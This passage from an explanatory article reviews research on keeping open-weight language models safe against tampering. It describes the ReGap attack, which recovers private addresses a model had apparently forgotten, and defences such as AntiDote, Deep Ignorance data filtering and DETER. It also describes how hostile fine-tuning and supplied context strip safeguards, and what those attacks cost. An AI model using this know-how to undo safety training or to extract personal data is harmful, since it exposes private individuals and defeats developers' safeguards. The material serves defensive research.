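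The ReGap method does not require any real addresses. The attacker asks the model for people's addresses, collects its answers, right or wrong, and trains a new LoRA on the 50 to which the model assigns the highest probability.

This raised the number of correct addresses by 6 to 21 out of 100, depending on the model. GPT-2 Medium went from 42 to 63. When Li and colleagues used a completely different set of people for the guesses, GPT-2 Medium still reached 57, although none of the 100 correct addresses appeared in the new training data.

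They then added the same LoRAs to a copy of GPT-2 Medium that had never seen the 100 addresses. It got 13 right both before and after, probably because work addresses often follow from people's names. The LoRAs had not taught the model the addresses or made it better at guessing in general. They helped only a model that had learned the addresses earlier, so the unrelated training had not removed all trace of the addresses.

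The models had not forgotten the addresses very thoroughly, though. GPT-2 Medium could still output 42 of them before the attack. The largest model had only four billion weights. The method also worked much less well when the researchers replaced the real addresses with random ones unrelated to the names.

ReGap also failed against explicit unlearning, in which the developer trains the model not to produce the private answers. With mild unlearning, the model gave 71.0 correct answers before the attack and 71.3 after it. With stronger unlearning, it gave 32 both times. This is encouraging for publishers who need to remove particular records, but the model still gave 32 correct addresses without any attack, and Li and colleagues do not claim that unlearning would withstand other attacks.

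### Training a model to resist

Researchers have also tried to make safety training harder to undo. *AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, AAAI 2026) trains a model against a simulated attacker. The attacker is a second neural network that takes as input the model's internal activity while the model processes a harmful request, and produces a LoRA update designed to make the model comply.

Training alternates between the attacker and the model. First the attacker improves its updates while the model stays fixed. Then the attacker stays fixed while training teaches the model to favour the safe reply even with the harmful update in place. A separate step, without the harmful update, trains the model on ordinary tasks to preserve its general ability. The model is trained through its own rank-16 LoRA.

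Sanyal and colleagues tested ten models by fine-tuning them on data that was 20% harmful. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies afterwards for three of them. Booster is a competing defence.

| Model | Standard fine-tuning | Booster | AntiDote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1% | 8.8% | 5.9% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 39.4% | 9.6% | 9.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.2% | 13.5% | 9.8% |

AntiDote greatly reduced unsafe replies without making the models worse at their tasks, but it did not always beat Booster. Booster did slightly better on Aya, against prompts that hid a harmful request among harmless instructions, and when the models were fine-tuned on school mathematics, where 6.5% of replies were unsafe with Booster and 8.8% with AntiDote.

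These are the developers' own tests, and claims in this field have often failed under outside scrutiny. *TamperBench* (2026), a public set of tests for such defences, cites a review showing that developers often report that a defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, while independent testers find that the best withstand several hundred. *TamperBench* also tested current defences of this type, and most failed. That does not refute AntiDote in particular, but a publisher should want independent results before relying on it.

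Weight recovery could remove AntiDote, like other safety LoRAs, if a publisher trained it separately into each merged sibling model instead of into their common ancestor.

### Leaving the knowledge out

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, says that safety fine-tuning is often a "wrapper" around abilities that remain in the model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) similarly concludes that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. Some researchers have therefore tried to prevent base models from acquiring dangerous knowledge.

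O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats from the training text. In their full filtering process, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, and a small language model then read those documents and decided which to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. A stricter version skipped the second check and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pre-training collection. Neither version noticeably harmed the models' general abilities.

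The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on relevant scientific papers. The filtered models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times the training that the best existing safeguards could withstand. For comparison, the researchers tested circuit breaking, which fine-tunes a finished model to disrupt its internal processing of dangerous material. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text soon removed circuit breaking's protection, but it did not change the filtered models' protection.

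Filtering the training text should also protect against weight recovery, because an attacker who recovers the base model's exact weights does not gain knowledge the base never learned. But the filtering has to happen before pre-training, so it doesn't help a publisher that already has a base model and wants to fix it by fine-tuning.

Ten thousand steps is also not a very high barrier. The attack took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, less than a twentieth of the GPU time Morris used for gpt-oss-20b-base. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run many more. They expect finding good training material to be harder, and note that the research dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce.

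Filtered models can also use dangerous information that they have not learned. When the researchers put a paper's abstract in the prompt, the models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

Filtering also does not work for every kind of behaviour. Removing toxic text from training data has not reliably made models harder to turn toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better for scientific knowledge because such knowledge is precise and comes from relatively few documents, while a model can be rude or compliant without knowing anything in particular. If they are right, a publisher can use filtering to keep certain facts out of a model, but not to make its refusals permanent.

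Filtering a full-size training dataset is harder than these experiments might suggest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as promising for open models but lists difficulties including high costs, filtering errors and reduced data quality. O'Brien and colleagues tested only fairly weak models, mostly with multiple-choice questions, and a better attack might have succeeded.

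Developers may be able to make removed knowledge even harder to restore by combining filtering with active suppression. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and periodically adjusted the weights during pre-training to make the model worse at predicting such text. To restore the missing knowledge to a model with one billion weights, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. However, this was a small model, and the attacker still succeeded with enough text.
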